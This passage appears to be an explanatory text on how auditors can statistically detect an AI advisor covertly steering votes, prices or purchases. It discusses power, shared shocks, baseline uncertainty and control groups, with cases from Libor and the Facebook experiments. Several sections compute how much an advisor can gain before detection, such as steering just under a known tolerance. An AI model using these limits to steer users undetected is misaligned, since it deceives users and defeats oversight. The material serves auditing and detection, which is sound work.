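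The researchers found 52 biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases they found favored women. Only 35 of the 52 had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, even though the tests used much stricter cutoffs than 5%. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

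The study could easily have missed weaker biases. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it had 80% power only for effects of about 4 to 5 points. When the researchers repeated the loan test on one model with five random seeds, they found a gender bias in all five runs but a bias toward ethnic minorities in only two. They would have needed about 137,000 pairs for each factor, 55 times their largest data set, to detect a half-point shift at a corrected significance level of 0.001 with decisions changing in 20% of pairs.

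The method also misses any factor that the language model does not suggest, and by design it excludes those that the tested model openly cites. Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method in 40 trials by instructing a model to discriminate secretly, and they detected the bias in 34. In the other six, the software that checks the model's reasoning wrongly marked the factor as cited. But they told the model always to approve one group and always to reject another, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the method can detect faint biases.

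### Choosing the test after seeing the data

A Bonferroni correction covers only the tests that the auditor counts. Suppose an auditor notices that A did unusually well among young suburban voters and runs one test, on that group. If the data had looked different, the auditor would have run a different test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". It does not require dishonesty, and nobody can correct for it afterwards, because nobody knows how many tests the auditor might have run. An advisor accused of steering could fairly object on these grounds.

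One response is *preregistration*, in which the auditor publishes the aims, groups, baseline, test and rules for excluding data before seeing the data. Readers can then count the tests. The drawback is that follow-up tests of surprising results carry less weight than the planned ones. An advisor could also read the plan and steer in ways it does not cover, so the auditor might deposit it with a third party and publish it only after collecting the data.

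An auditor can also split the sample, exploring one part freely and testing the resulting idea on the rest. *Biases in the Blind Spot* did this and kept nearly all its data for testing, because it used only 1% to 2% of the applications to generate candidates. Splitting sacrifices much more power when the auditor has to find the pattern in the outcomes themselves. Suppose the auditor in the close-district example uses half the votes to pick the ten districts that look most suspicious. On average, fewer than three of them will be close districts. The rest will be safe districts, where steering pushes voters slightly toward B and so cancels part of the effect. A test of those ten districts on the other half of the votes therefore has an average z of about 0.4 and a power of little more than 10%.

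E-values let an auditor explore without setting data aside. The auditor can choose each bet after studying all earlier results, as long as the bet comes before the next observation. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* to let an auditor decide along the way which groups to test and when to stop, while keeping the false-alarm rate under control. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

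Zhou and colleagues' method can also show that an auditor's search has failed to find a problem. They prove that this failure is evidence of there being no problem only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one had it existed.

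## Shared shocks in votes and prices

The pooled test can detect a half-point push among a million receivers because their chance deviations largely cancel. They cancel only if receivers choose independently. But voters live through the same recession and hear about the same last-minute scandal, and investors read the same headlines. Such an event, called a *shared shock*, moves many receivers in the same direction, so its effect does not cancel when the auditor adds up their choices.

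### How correlation limits a sample

Suppose n receivers make one choice each. Every choice has variance σ², and any two choices have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share who pick A:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a term from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the number of times by which correlation multiplies the variance. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent receivers who would carry as much information:

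n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If ρ is above zero, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many receivers there are.

If ρ is 0.001, two receivers make the same choice 50.05% of the time instead of 50%, a difference nobody would notice by watching them. But among a million receivers the design effect is about 1,000, so they provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent receivers. The table shows how this affects the test for a half-point push.

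| Receivers | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of the share of A | Average z | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 5.2 percentage points | 0.10 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.2 percentage points | 0.22 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 1.7 percentage points | 0.30 | 9% |
| 1 million | 999 | 1.6 percentage points | 0.32 | 9% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 0.32 | 9% |

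With independent receivers, the average z for a million was 10. With shared shocks, it is only one third, and adding receivers barely raises it. Reaching 80% power would require 1/ρ to be at least 62,000.

An auditor who overlooked the correlation would also raise many false alarms. The ordinary pooled test assumes that the share has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, when the true figure is 1.6. The auditor would therefore report steering in about 48% of unsteered elections. Raising the threshold to five of the assumed standard deviations would lower this only to 44%.

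Suppose a shock moves everyone's probability of choosing A from 50% to 50% + S, and each receiver then chooses A independently with that probability. If S has a standard deviation of s, the correlation between two receivers' choices is s²/0.25, so shocks of about 1.6 percentage points produce a ρ of 0.001. Within one contest, a shock of half a percentage point toward A and steering of half a point toward A produce identical data, so the auditor can learn how large shocks usually are only from other contests.

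Shared shocks also let an advisor gain more votes before detection becomes likely. With ρ at 0.001, the detectable shift levels off at about 3.9 percentage points, so the gain grows in proportion to the number of receivers rather than to its square root. The gain is about 39,000 votes among a million receivers, compared with 1,240 if they were independent, and 3.9 million votes among 100 million receivers.

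The same shocks make steering less decisive. In an otherwise even race, a half-point push raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%, whereas with independent voters it would have made A's victory almost certain. In the market example, correlated investors would produce net orders with a standard deviation of about 31,600 shares, so a surplus of 10,000 would not look unusual to the market makers in Kyle's model.

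### Correlation within groups

Correlation reduces power less when it is confined to small groups, such as households or towns, because the design effect then depends on group size rather than the size of the whole sample.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, calculated this for a study that tested whether language models that judge many items in one conversation drift toward their earlier verdicts. The study produced 8,387 scores, each comparing up to ten judgments made after earlier verdicts with judgments of the same item in a fresh conversation. But the scores covered only 63 items, or about 133 per item, and scores for the same item had a correlation of 0.066. The design effect is 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7, so the scores are equivalent to about 870 independent ones. More scores on the same items could not have raised that number above 63/0.066, or about 950.

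Even 870 may be too high. Scores from the same model had a correlation of only 0.026, but there were about 700 per model, which gives a design effect of about 19. The data are therefore worth at most about 440 independent scores for conclusions about language models in general, rather than just the 12 in the study.

Ignoring such groups can make a doubtful result look overwhelming. For the study's content moderation items, an ordinary test gave a p-value below one in ten million, but when Temkit resampled whole items instead of single scores, the 95% interval included zero.

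### An election is one draw of the shock

All the voters in an election experience the same shock, so the result gives the auditor one draw of that shock, whether a thousand people vote or 100 million. To judge whether the result is suspicious, the auditor needs to know how far the results of unsteered elections usually depart from forecasts.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of the campaigns. The typical error in a candidate's share of the two-party vote was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most reported margins of error imply. For Senate polls, 95% confidence intervals contained the result 73% of the time.

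One model used to estimate how much of their error the polls in an election shared represents each poll as the true result plus three components: a bias common to all polls in that election, ordinary sampling variation, and extra variation between polls. Averaging many polls shrinks the last two but leaves the common bias unchanged. Ignoring direction, the common bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races.

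If these common biases are centered on zero and approximately normal, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times their average size. Multiplying that standard deviation by 2.487 gives a rough estimate of the shift that an auditor could detect with 80% power by comparing the result with the average of unlimited polls.

| Office | Error expected from sampling alone | Actual error of a poll | Average common bias | Push needed for 80% power | Largest effective sample size |
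|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 2.1 points | 6.5 points | 360 |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | 7.2 points | 300 |
| President, by state | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 3.7 points | 1,100 |

A ρ of 0.001 is therefore about right for a presidential race in one state and too optimistic for the other two offices. In a presidential contest with a million voters, this comparison would reach 80% power only if steering won about 37,000 extra votes for A, moving the margin by 75,000.

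Later evidence suggests the thresholds can be higher still. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, a 2017 paper that extends the same model, found much more bias in the 2016 presidential election than in earlier ones. High numbers of undecided voters explained a sizeable part of the increase. In *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election.

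Comparing votes with polls would also miss most of the effect if the advisor began steering before the polls were taken, because respondents' answers would already reflect the steering.

### Prices and the joint-hypothesis problem

An auditor who suspects that steering has distorted a price has to estimate what the price would otherwise have been. That requires a model of the fair price. The difference between the actual price and the model's estimate is then

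distortion + error in the model.

A significant difference may mean that someone distorted the price or that the model is wrong. Economists call this the *joint-hypothesis problem*. It is best known from Eugene Fama's work on market efficiency, where every test of efficiency also tests a theory of what prices should be.

More trades do not solve the problem. If the model omits a reason why investors demand a higher return this month, it misprices every trade in the same direction. This error plays the same role as the shared shock in an election.

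Suppose a model estimates an interest rate with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point, and steering moves the rate by a quarter of a basis point. If the errors were independent from day to day, 80% power would require about 2,500 trading days, or ten years. In practice errors persist because the model probably omits the same factors from one day to the next, so ten years of data would contain far fewer than 2,500 independent errors.

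### Libor: what the screens found and what the emails showed

The London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor) shows how differently statistics and direct evidence can perform in detecting steering. Until 2011, 16 banks each submitted a daily estimate of the rate at which they could borrow dollars, and dollar Libor was the average of the middle eight estimates. Contracts worth trillions of dollars used that average, so a small distortion affected a great many borrowers and lenders.

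In May 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks' Libor submissions looked too low given the price of insurance against their default, which it used to estimate the fair rate. The gap between the submissions and that estimate could mean that the banks were hiding their borrowing costs, or that the price of default insurance was a poor guide to those costs.

*Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) compared Libor with other short-term borrowing rates, and individual banks' submissions with insurance prices and the banks' market values, from January 2007 to May 2008. It found some anomalous submissions but concluded that the evidence was "inconsistent with a material manipulation" of the one-month dollar rate.

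*How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012) revisits two odd patterns, that Libor had barely moved for nearly a year and that the banks had submitted almost identical rates. The similarity could be explained by collusion or by banks acting separately. The paper argues that a statistical screen can add evidence of illegal behavior but can never be the final proof.

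Three months later, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, fined Barclays £59.5 million. Its *Final Notice* (2012) rests mainly on emails, instant messages, telephone calls and evidence from the employees who made the submissions. Between January 2005 and May 2009, the bank's derivatives traders made at least 173 requests for dollar submissions that would help their own positions. One employee admitted adjusting submissions by one or two basis points to comply. Separately, the regulator found that managers had told staff during the financial crisis to reduce submissions so that the bank would not look short of money, a practice the regulator's auditors later called "lowballing".

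The messages sometimes contained the baseline that outsiders had tried to estimate. In March 2006, a trader asked for a low three-month rate, and the submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting". If one bank cuts its submission by one basis point, an average of eight submissions falls by at most an eighth of a basis point. But another trader had written that the desk had about $80 billion depending on that day's rate. An eighth of a basis point on that sum over three months is worth $250,000.

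This is also why the early screen and the regulator could both have been right. The screen tested for a material distortion of the published one-month rate, whereas the regulator, the Financial Services Authority, found small tilts in one bank's submissions. It wrote of a "risk" that the published rates would be manipulated but did not estimate how far they had moved.

Traders sometimes wanted a high rate and sometimes a low one, so their requests could cancel out in a long-run average. The regulator used the messages to identify which direction traders wanted on each day. It checked 111 dollar requests against Barclays' submission on the previous day and the bank's rank among its competitors. About 70% of submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear.

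Excluding unclear cases, about 78 of 93 submissions went the way the trader wanted. That is 6.5 standard deviations above the half expected if each were equally likely to go either way. The evidence is weaker than this figure implies, because traders may have asked for moves the market was making anyway, and requests covering several days are not independent.

Intent was harder to prove than influence. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions in July 2025. It held that a submission was an opinion, typically chosen from a range of defensible rates. A trader's influence did not by itself make the submission dishonest, and the trial judges should have left the question of dishonesty to the juries. The court added that a properly directed jury could have convicted on the "ample evidence" available.

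The Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions on October 7, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). It quashed another on October 9. The Serious Fraud Office's investigation had led to nine convictions, according to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025, since updated), and eight have now been overturned. These rulings concern the criminal trials, not the regulator's findings against Barclays.

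### Contrasts within a district or day

An auditor can remove the effect of a shared shock by comparing receivers who got the advice with receivers who experienced the same shock but did not get the advice. Suppose half the voters in a district used the advisor and half did not. If a scandal moves both halves by two points, subtracting one half's shift from the other's cancels the scandal's effect without removing the effect of steering.

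With a million voters split evenly between users and non-users of the advisor, the difference between the two groups has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A half-point push then has an average z of 5 and is almost certain to be detected. If only 8% of voters used the advisor, the average z is 2.7 and the power is 86%. An even split needs about 247,000 voters for 80% power, four times the 62,000 needed with a known baseline and independent receivers, because the auditor has to measure the unsteered group as well.

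The method assumes that the shock affects both groups equally. People who ask chatbots about an election may be younger than those who don't, and a dispute over student debt could move them more. Even with unlimited data, the auditor can reach 80% power only if the difference between the groups' shocks has a standard deviation below about 0.2 percentage points. Randomly choosing who gets the advice would solve this. The method also assumes that users don't pass the steering on to nonusers. If they do, the difference between the groups' votes shrinks. Because ballots are secret, the auditor also has to rely on surveys or compare areas where usage differs.

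Comparing a race with another contest on the same ballot improves power only a little. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polling biases for different offices in the same state had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. If two biases have the same standard deviation, subtracting one from the other reduces the variation only when their correlation is above 0.5. A better method subtracts only the part of one bias that the other predicts. At a correlation of 0.5, this leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the standard deviation. In a Senate race, the push needed for 80% power would fall from 6.5 points to about 5.7.

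For prices, the equivalent is to compare banks or assets on the same day. News that moves all interest rates then cancels, but so does any tilt that all the banks share. From September 2007 to the end of 2008, Barclays' three-month dollar submissions were among the four highest, or tied with them, 89% of the time. The bank believed its competitors were submitting rates that were too low. On March 17, 2008, a manager confirmed that staff should match the market, and Barclays cut its 12-month submission by 46 basis points, from the highest of all the banks to below seven others. A same-day comparison would have made Barclays look suspicious before the instruction and normal afterwards.

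### Many separate contests

An auditor can gain power by adding contests even when adding voters doesn't help, because each new contest can bring a new shock. With independent shocks and a ρ of 0.001, the auditor needs about 62 contests to detect a half-point push with 80% power. With the polling errors in the table above, the auditor needs about 56 state presidential contests, 171 Senate races or 206 races for governor. The data of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues span 16 years and include 188 races for governor, fewer than the 206 needed.

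Fainter steering still can't be detected in practice. Detecting a push of 0.02 percentage points would take about 39,000 elections with shared shocks and a ρ of 0.001, compared with 39 if voters were independent.

These numbers assume that the advisor pushes toward the same side in every contest, or that the auditor knows which side it favors in each. They also assume that the shocks are independent. Fifty states voting on the same day share national news, and their pollsters make similar mistakes. If the shocks in different contests have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect applies again at the level of contests. Even with unlimited contests, the average result would have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the power to detect a half-point push would never exceed 26%. Elections in different years are better evidence than many on one day, but collecting them takes years,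 and the advisor may have changed by then.

### Staggered exposure

When an advisor reaches different places at different times, the auditor can combine comparisons over time with comparisons between places. Suppose a voting guide launches in half of the districts before one election and in the rest before the next. A simple model of A's share in district d at election t is

share = a_d + b_t + ε × x_dt + u_dt.

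Here a_d is the district's usual support for A, b_t is the national shock, x_dt is 1 if voters have the guide and 0 if they don't, and u_dt is a local shock. The auditor calculates how much A's share changed in the districts that got the guide early, then subtracts the change in the others. The usual support cancels in each district's change, and the national shock cancels in the subtraction. Economists call this method *difference in differences*.

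The local shocks remain. If they are independent across D districts, each with a standard deviation of v, the estimate has a standard deviation of v√(8/D). With 100 districts and a v of one percentage point, the power to detect a half-point push is about 55%. Reaching 80% power takes about 200 districts.

The crucial assumption is that the two groups of districts would have changed equally without the guide. It fails if the company launched first in places that were already moving toward A. The auditor can check whether the groups moved together in earlier elections, but not whether they would have done so in this one without the guide. Once every district has the guide, no unexposed group remains, and districts that got it earlier can serve as the comparison group only if its effect on them has stopped changing.

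Even without a staggered launch, an auditor may know when the incentive to steer is strongest. Many interest-rate futures settled at the Libor or Euribor rate published on the third Monday of March, June, September and December. The auditor could compare each bank's submissions on those days with those just before and after. This assumes that nothing else, such as unusual demand for cash, sets those days apart.

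Investigations can also provide a contrast. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a study of Libor submissions from 2001 to 2012, found evidence consistent with banks manipulating the rate both for profit and to appear creditworthy. The evidence was stronger for banks that regulators later punished, and it disappeared for all banks after the investigations began in 2010. An error in the model of the fair rate could explain both findings only if it followed the same pattern across banks and over time. That is possible, since the financial crisis had also eased by then, but it requires a much more specific coincidence than the model simply being wrong.

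## When the unsteered baseline is unknown

If 50.5% of a million receivers choose A, an auditor can be almost certain that the probability of choosing A is above 50%. That is evidence of steering only if the probability would otherwise have been 50%. In practice, an auditor has to estimate this baseline from past behavior, surveys or people who did not get the advice, and more data on the advised receivers cannot correct an error in that estimate.

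### A limit that more data cannot lower

Suppose the auditor knows only that the baseline lies within δ of 50%. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every baseline in that range, the auditor has to set the threshold as if the baseline were at the top of it:

0.5 + δ + 1.645 × 0.5/√n.

If the true baseline is 50%, steering moves the average share to 0.5 + ε. For 80% power, the auditor then needs

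n = 6.18 × 0.25 / (ε − δ)².

This is the earlier formula with ε − δ in place of ε. For a push of half a percentage point, it gives the following sample sizes.

| Uncertainty about the baseline (δ) | Choices needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| None | 62,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 97,000 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 247,000 |
| 0.4 percentage points | 1.5 million |
| 0.5 percentage points or more | No number is enough |

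When δ is half a point, an unsteered population could also produce a share of 50.5%, so the power stays at 5% however many receivers there are. With a larger δ, the power falls toward zero as the number of receivers grows. If the true baseline is at the bottom of the range instead of the middle, adding receivers increases the power only if steering exceeds 2δ.

This changes how much an advisor can gain before the test reaches 80% power. With a known baseline, the gain was about 1.24√n choices. It is now

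nδ + 1.24√n.

If δ is half a point, the gain is about 6,200 choices among a million receivers and 512,000 among 100 million. With a known baseline, the gains would be 1,240 and 12,400. The first term grows in proportion to the number of receivers, so a larger audience no longer makes the advisor relatively easier to catch. Shared shocks have the same effect within one contest, but they average out over many contests if they are independent. A baseline error may not average out, because the same error recurs in every contest if, for example, A's name always comes first on the page and the auditor has not allowed for that.

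Radio engineers call this kind of limit a *signal-to-noise wall*, a subject that Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai analyzed in 2008. Suppose a detector looks for a faint transmission by measuring the total power on a channel. Engineers know the noise power only to within a factor u, so it could be anywhere from 1/u to u times its nominal level. A silent channel with strong noise has power u. A channel with weak noise and a transmission has power 1/u plus the signal. The detector can reliably tell these cases apart only if the signal exceeds

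u − 1/u.

If u is 1.1, the wall is about 0.19, so the detector will miss some signals weaker than 19% of the nominal noise power however long it runs. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same formula to brain–computer interfaces, which detect a user's deliberate signals in electrical recordings of the brain. The averaging time needed grows without limit as the signal weakens toward the wall.

Engineers can detect weaker signals by measuring the noise at the same time on nearby frequencies where nobody is transmitting. An auditor can do something similar by observing people who did not get the advice.

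### Why a huge dataset can give a bad baseline

An auditor might hope to pin down the baseline by collecting a very large number of survey answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why this can fail. Let f be the share of the population in the dataset, σ the standard deviation of the choice, and ρ the correlation across the population between being in the dataset and choosing A. The error in the dataset's share of A is then exactly

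ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. The average among recorded people differs from the population average by the covariance between being recorded and choosing A, divided by f. Being recorded is a yes-or-no variable with standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), and substituting this gives the formula. The formula requires only that the recorded answers are true.

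Meng estimated ρ from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election. For support for Donald Trump it was about −0.005, which looks negligible. But in a dataset covering 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, it produces an error of

0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

A simple random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size. The conventional 95% margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.07 percentage points, so an auditor who relied on it would be badly overconfident. Meng calls this overconfidence, which grows with the amount of data, the Big Data Paradox.

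Very little selection is enough to cause it. In an evenly divided electorate, ρ is −0.005 if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer the survey. Random sampling keeps ρ close to 1/√N in a population of N people, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that other ways of collecting data don't guarantee this. For 230 million voters, 1/√N is about 0.00007, roughly 1/75 of the correlation Meng found.

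The problem persisted in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on a survey of 60,000 Americans selected by the pollster to match the adult population. Among respondents who had verifiably voted, the average correlation for Trump was −0.0030. Using all respondents, Chooi calculated that the state samples, which ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, were only as informative as random samples of 12 to 22 people. The 4,222 Texans were as informative as a random sample of 19, about the same as the 88 people from Wyoming.

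Those figures come from unweighted answers, and pollsters normally apply weights to correct for who responds. When Chooi corrected the 2024 survey with the correlations from 2016, the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 percentage points to 5, which is still ten times the push in the running example. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both elections, which might not be true next time.

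*Big data, big problems* (2021) is a reply to researchers who had applied Meng's framework to surveys about Covid vaccination. It objects that the correlation ignores errors other than sampling bias and does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The second point matters to an auditor because a survey that understates support for A by two points gives a poor baseline but can still measure a change of half a point, provided the bias stays the same.

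### When harmless differences become significant

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and treat an approximate baseline as exact. Suppose nobody is steering, but 50.2% of receivers choose A because its name comes first on the page. A pooled test against a baseline of 50% raises a false alarm about 11% of the time with 10,000 receivers and 99% of the time with a million. The difference from 50% is real, but it comes from the order of the names rather than from steering. Any dataset of this size probably contains many such differences.

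The remedy is to choose a tolerance before seeing the data and test whether the shift exceeds it, instead of testing whether the shift exceeds zero. With a tolerance of Δ, the test statistic becomes

z = (share of A − 0.5 − Δ) / (0.5/√n).

Suppose the auditor decides that ordinary causes could raise the share of A by up to 0.3 percentage points. With a million receivers, the auditor can reach one of three conclusions.

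| Observed share of A | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion with a tolerance of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2% | 50.12% to 50.28% | Within the tolerance |
| 50.3% | 50.22% to 50.38% | Undecided |
| 50.5% | 50.42% to 50.58% | Evidence of steering |

All three results would be highly significant in a test against 50%.

A result within the tolerance does not rule out steering by the advisor. If ordinary causes could also have lowered the baseline to 49.7%, a share of 50.2% might include half a point of steering. The auditor therefore has to compare the share with the lowest plausible baseline before ruling out meaningful steering, and with the highest before reporting steering.

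With this tolerance, detecting a half-point push takes about 386,000 choices instead of 62,000. An advisor who knows the tolerance can also steer up to it with little risk of detection, gaining 3,000 votes among a million voters and moving the margin by 6,000. To detect smaller shifts, the auditor needs a more precise estimate of the baseline, because setting the tolerance below the real uncertainty about the baseline brings the false alarms back.

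### Measuring the baseline with a comparison group

The best way to get a comparison group is to choose at random who receives the advice. The people left out form a *control group*. On average, random assignment gives both groups the same baseline, so the auditor doesn't need to know it. The groups' baselines differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups grow.

The auditor compares the two shares of A. Each share varies by chance, so their variances add. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

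(z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / ε²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of choosing A with and without the advice. The test is now two-sided, because a comparison of this kind usually allows for a shift in either direction, so z_{α/2} is 1.960. In the running example, the auditor needs

(1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.5 / 0.000025 ≈ 157,000 people per group.

The total is 314,000, about five times the 62,000 needed with a known baseline. Measuring the control group quadruples the number, and the two-sided test adds another 27%.

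Companies usually keep control groups small because they want most users to have the normal service. The next table shows different ways to divide a million people between the two groups.

| People in the control group | Standard error of the difference | Average z | Power at a two-sided 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.50 percentage points | 1.0 | 17% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 0.23 percentage points | 2.2 | 59% |
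| 100,000 (10%) | 0.17 percentage points | 3.0 | 85% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 0.10 percentage points | 5.0 | 99.9% |

The smaller group limits the precision, so with fewer than about 78,000 people in the control group, the auditor cannot reach 80% power even with unlimited data on everyone else.

### The 2010 Facebook experiment

Facebook ran the first of its large turnout experiments during the US congressional elections of November 2, 2010. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* that it included every US adult who used the site that day. About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their News Feed that encouraged them to vote and included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000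 saw no message.

The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than in the control group, which saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17 points (p = 0.02). If the matched users were spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the control group had only about 63,000 people, and its small size accounts for nearly all of the standard error.

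The message without pictures had an estimated effect of zero, with a standard error of 0.28 points. Bond and colleagues say this raises doubts about appeals that only give information. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to +0.55 points, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the half-point shift in the running example.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with pictures directly brought about 60,000 more people to the polls. Jones and colleagues, who used the same method for the 2012 experiment, explain that it multiplies the effect by the number of matched users assigned the message, then divides by 0.4 because the voting records covered about 40% of registered voters. This assumes that the message had no effect on users the researchers could not match. If the message had raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points among all 60 million people who saw it, the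 total would have been about 234,000 votes. Even under the cautious assumption, the standard error gives a range of roughly 9,000 to 110,000 votes.

In 2012, the simple difference between the groups was 0.17 points and not significant. The significant estimate of 0.24 points came from an analysis that adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. Such adjustments are legitimate and can make an estimate more precise, but an auditor should preregister them, because the significance of a result this close to the threshold can depend on which adjustments are made.

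### Purchases are noisier than votes

Advertisers face a problem similar to the auditor's, except that they want to prove their own messages changed what people did. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 large experiments with major US retailers and brokerages, which spent $2.8 million on the ads. Although most of the experiments reached millions of customers, the typical 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to tell a large profit from a large loss.

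Sales are so noisy because most people buy nothing from a given retailer in a given week and a few spend a lot. In these experiments, the standard deviation of a person's spending was commonly about ten times the average. The 2013 working version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, describes a typical campaign for a retailer:

- The ads cost 14 cents per person.
- The average person spends $7 with the retailer over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75.
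- Half of any extra sales is gross profit, so a 25% return requires 35 cents of extra sales per person.

By the two-group formula, detecting an effect of 35 cents against a standard deviation of $75 takes about 720,000 people per group. That would show only that the ads did something. To tell a 25% return from breaking even, the advertiser has to detect the 7-cent difference between 35 and 28 cents. That difference is a fifth of the full effect, so detecting it takes 25 times the data, or about 18 million people per group. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than ten million person-weeks of data.

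Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably have distinguished a 50% return from breaking even. The findings apply to large, established companies; small firms and new products may be different, according to the working version.

An auditor who suspects that a shopping assistant favors product A can avoid some of this noise by recording which product each buyer chose instead of how much they spent. But the test then misses steering that persuades people to spend more or to buy something they would otherwise have gone without.

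### Doing without a control group

If nobody has run an experiment, the auditor might compare users of the advisor with similar non-users, but the two groups might have behaved differently even without the advisor. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that costs half a cent per view and earns $30 in profit from each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times the break-even effect.

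Statistical adjustment can remove some of the difference. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested how much it removes, using Facebook ad experiments from 2019 and 2020. They had 663 pairs of test and control groups, most with several measured outcomes, which they counted as 1,673 randomized trials. A typical experiment included more than seven million people. About 77% of the test group saw the ad. The rest missed it, for instance because they did not visit the site or another advertiser outbid the company.

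The researchers first calculated each ad's effect by comparing the test and control groups. They then tried to get the same result without the control group, by comparing people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who had not. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about users for this comparison, including age, interests, past activity and Facebook's own prediction of whether a person would respond.

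They tried two methods. *Propensity score matching* estimates each person's probability of seeing the ad and compares people with similar probabilities. *Double machine learning* also predicts how likely each person is to buy, and uses both predictions to adjust the comparison. The table gives the median *lift*, the number of extra actions the ad caused as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway.

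| Outcome | Randomized trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experiment's in 75% of trials, and matching estimates did in 89%. Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a simple comparison of people who had and had not seen the ad, but not close enough to be reliable.

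Advertising may be an especially hard case because Facebook's system shows ads to people who are likely to respond. An advisor that answers whoever asks does not select its audience, although its users still select themselves. But an outside auditor would know far less about those users than Gordon and colleagues knew about Facebook's, and would be looking for a smaller effect. A push from 50% to 50.5% is a lift of 1%, whereas the median gap between the double machine learning estimate and the experiment was 57 percentage points of lift for final steps such as purchases.

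### Who can run a holdout

A *holdout* is a control group of users from whom a company withholds part of its service. Usually only the company can create one, because it decides what each user sees. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), a study of how vote reminders on social media affect voting intentions, notes that independent researchers without access to a platform cannot determine its full influence. They can simulate the platform or monitor what it sends to users. They can also randomize a chatbot they run themselves, as in the stealth persuasion experiment mentioned earlier, but this shows what such a chatbot can do, not what a company's advisor is doing.

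Facebook's advertising tool shows that a platform can run good holdouts routinely. It randomly assigns users to a test or control group and lets the ad compete for space in both. When the ad wins a space in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead, at a small cost to itself. The user therefore sees the ad they would have seen without the campaign.

Outsiders can check part of this work. Gordon and colleagues tested whether each experiment had divided its users in the planned proportions. About 5% of the p-values were below 0.05, as expected by chance. But this test checks only the sizes of the groups, so it can miss other errors. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed a bug that had given advertisers incorrect results for about a year. Gordon and colleagues avoided the bug by taking their data from an earlier stage of the process, which an outside auditor could not have done.

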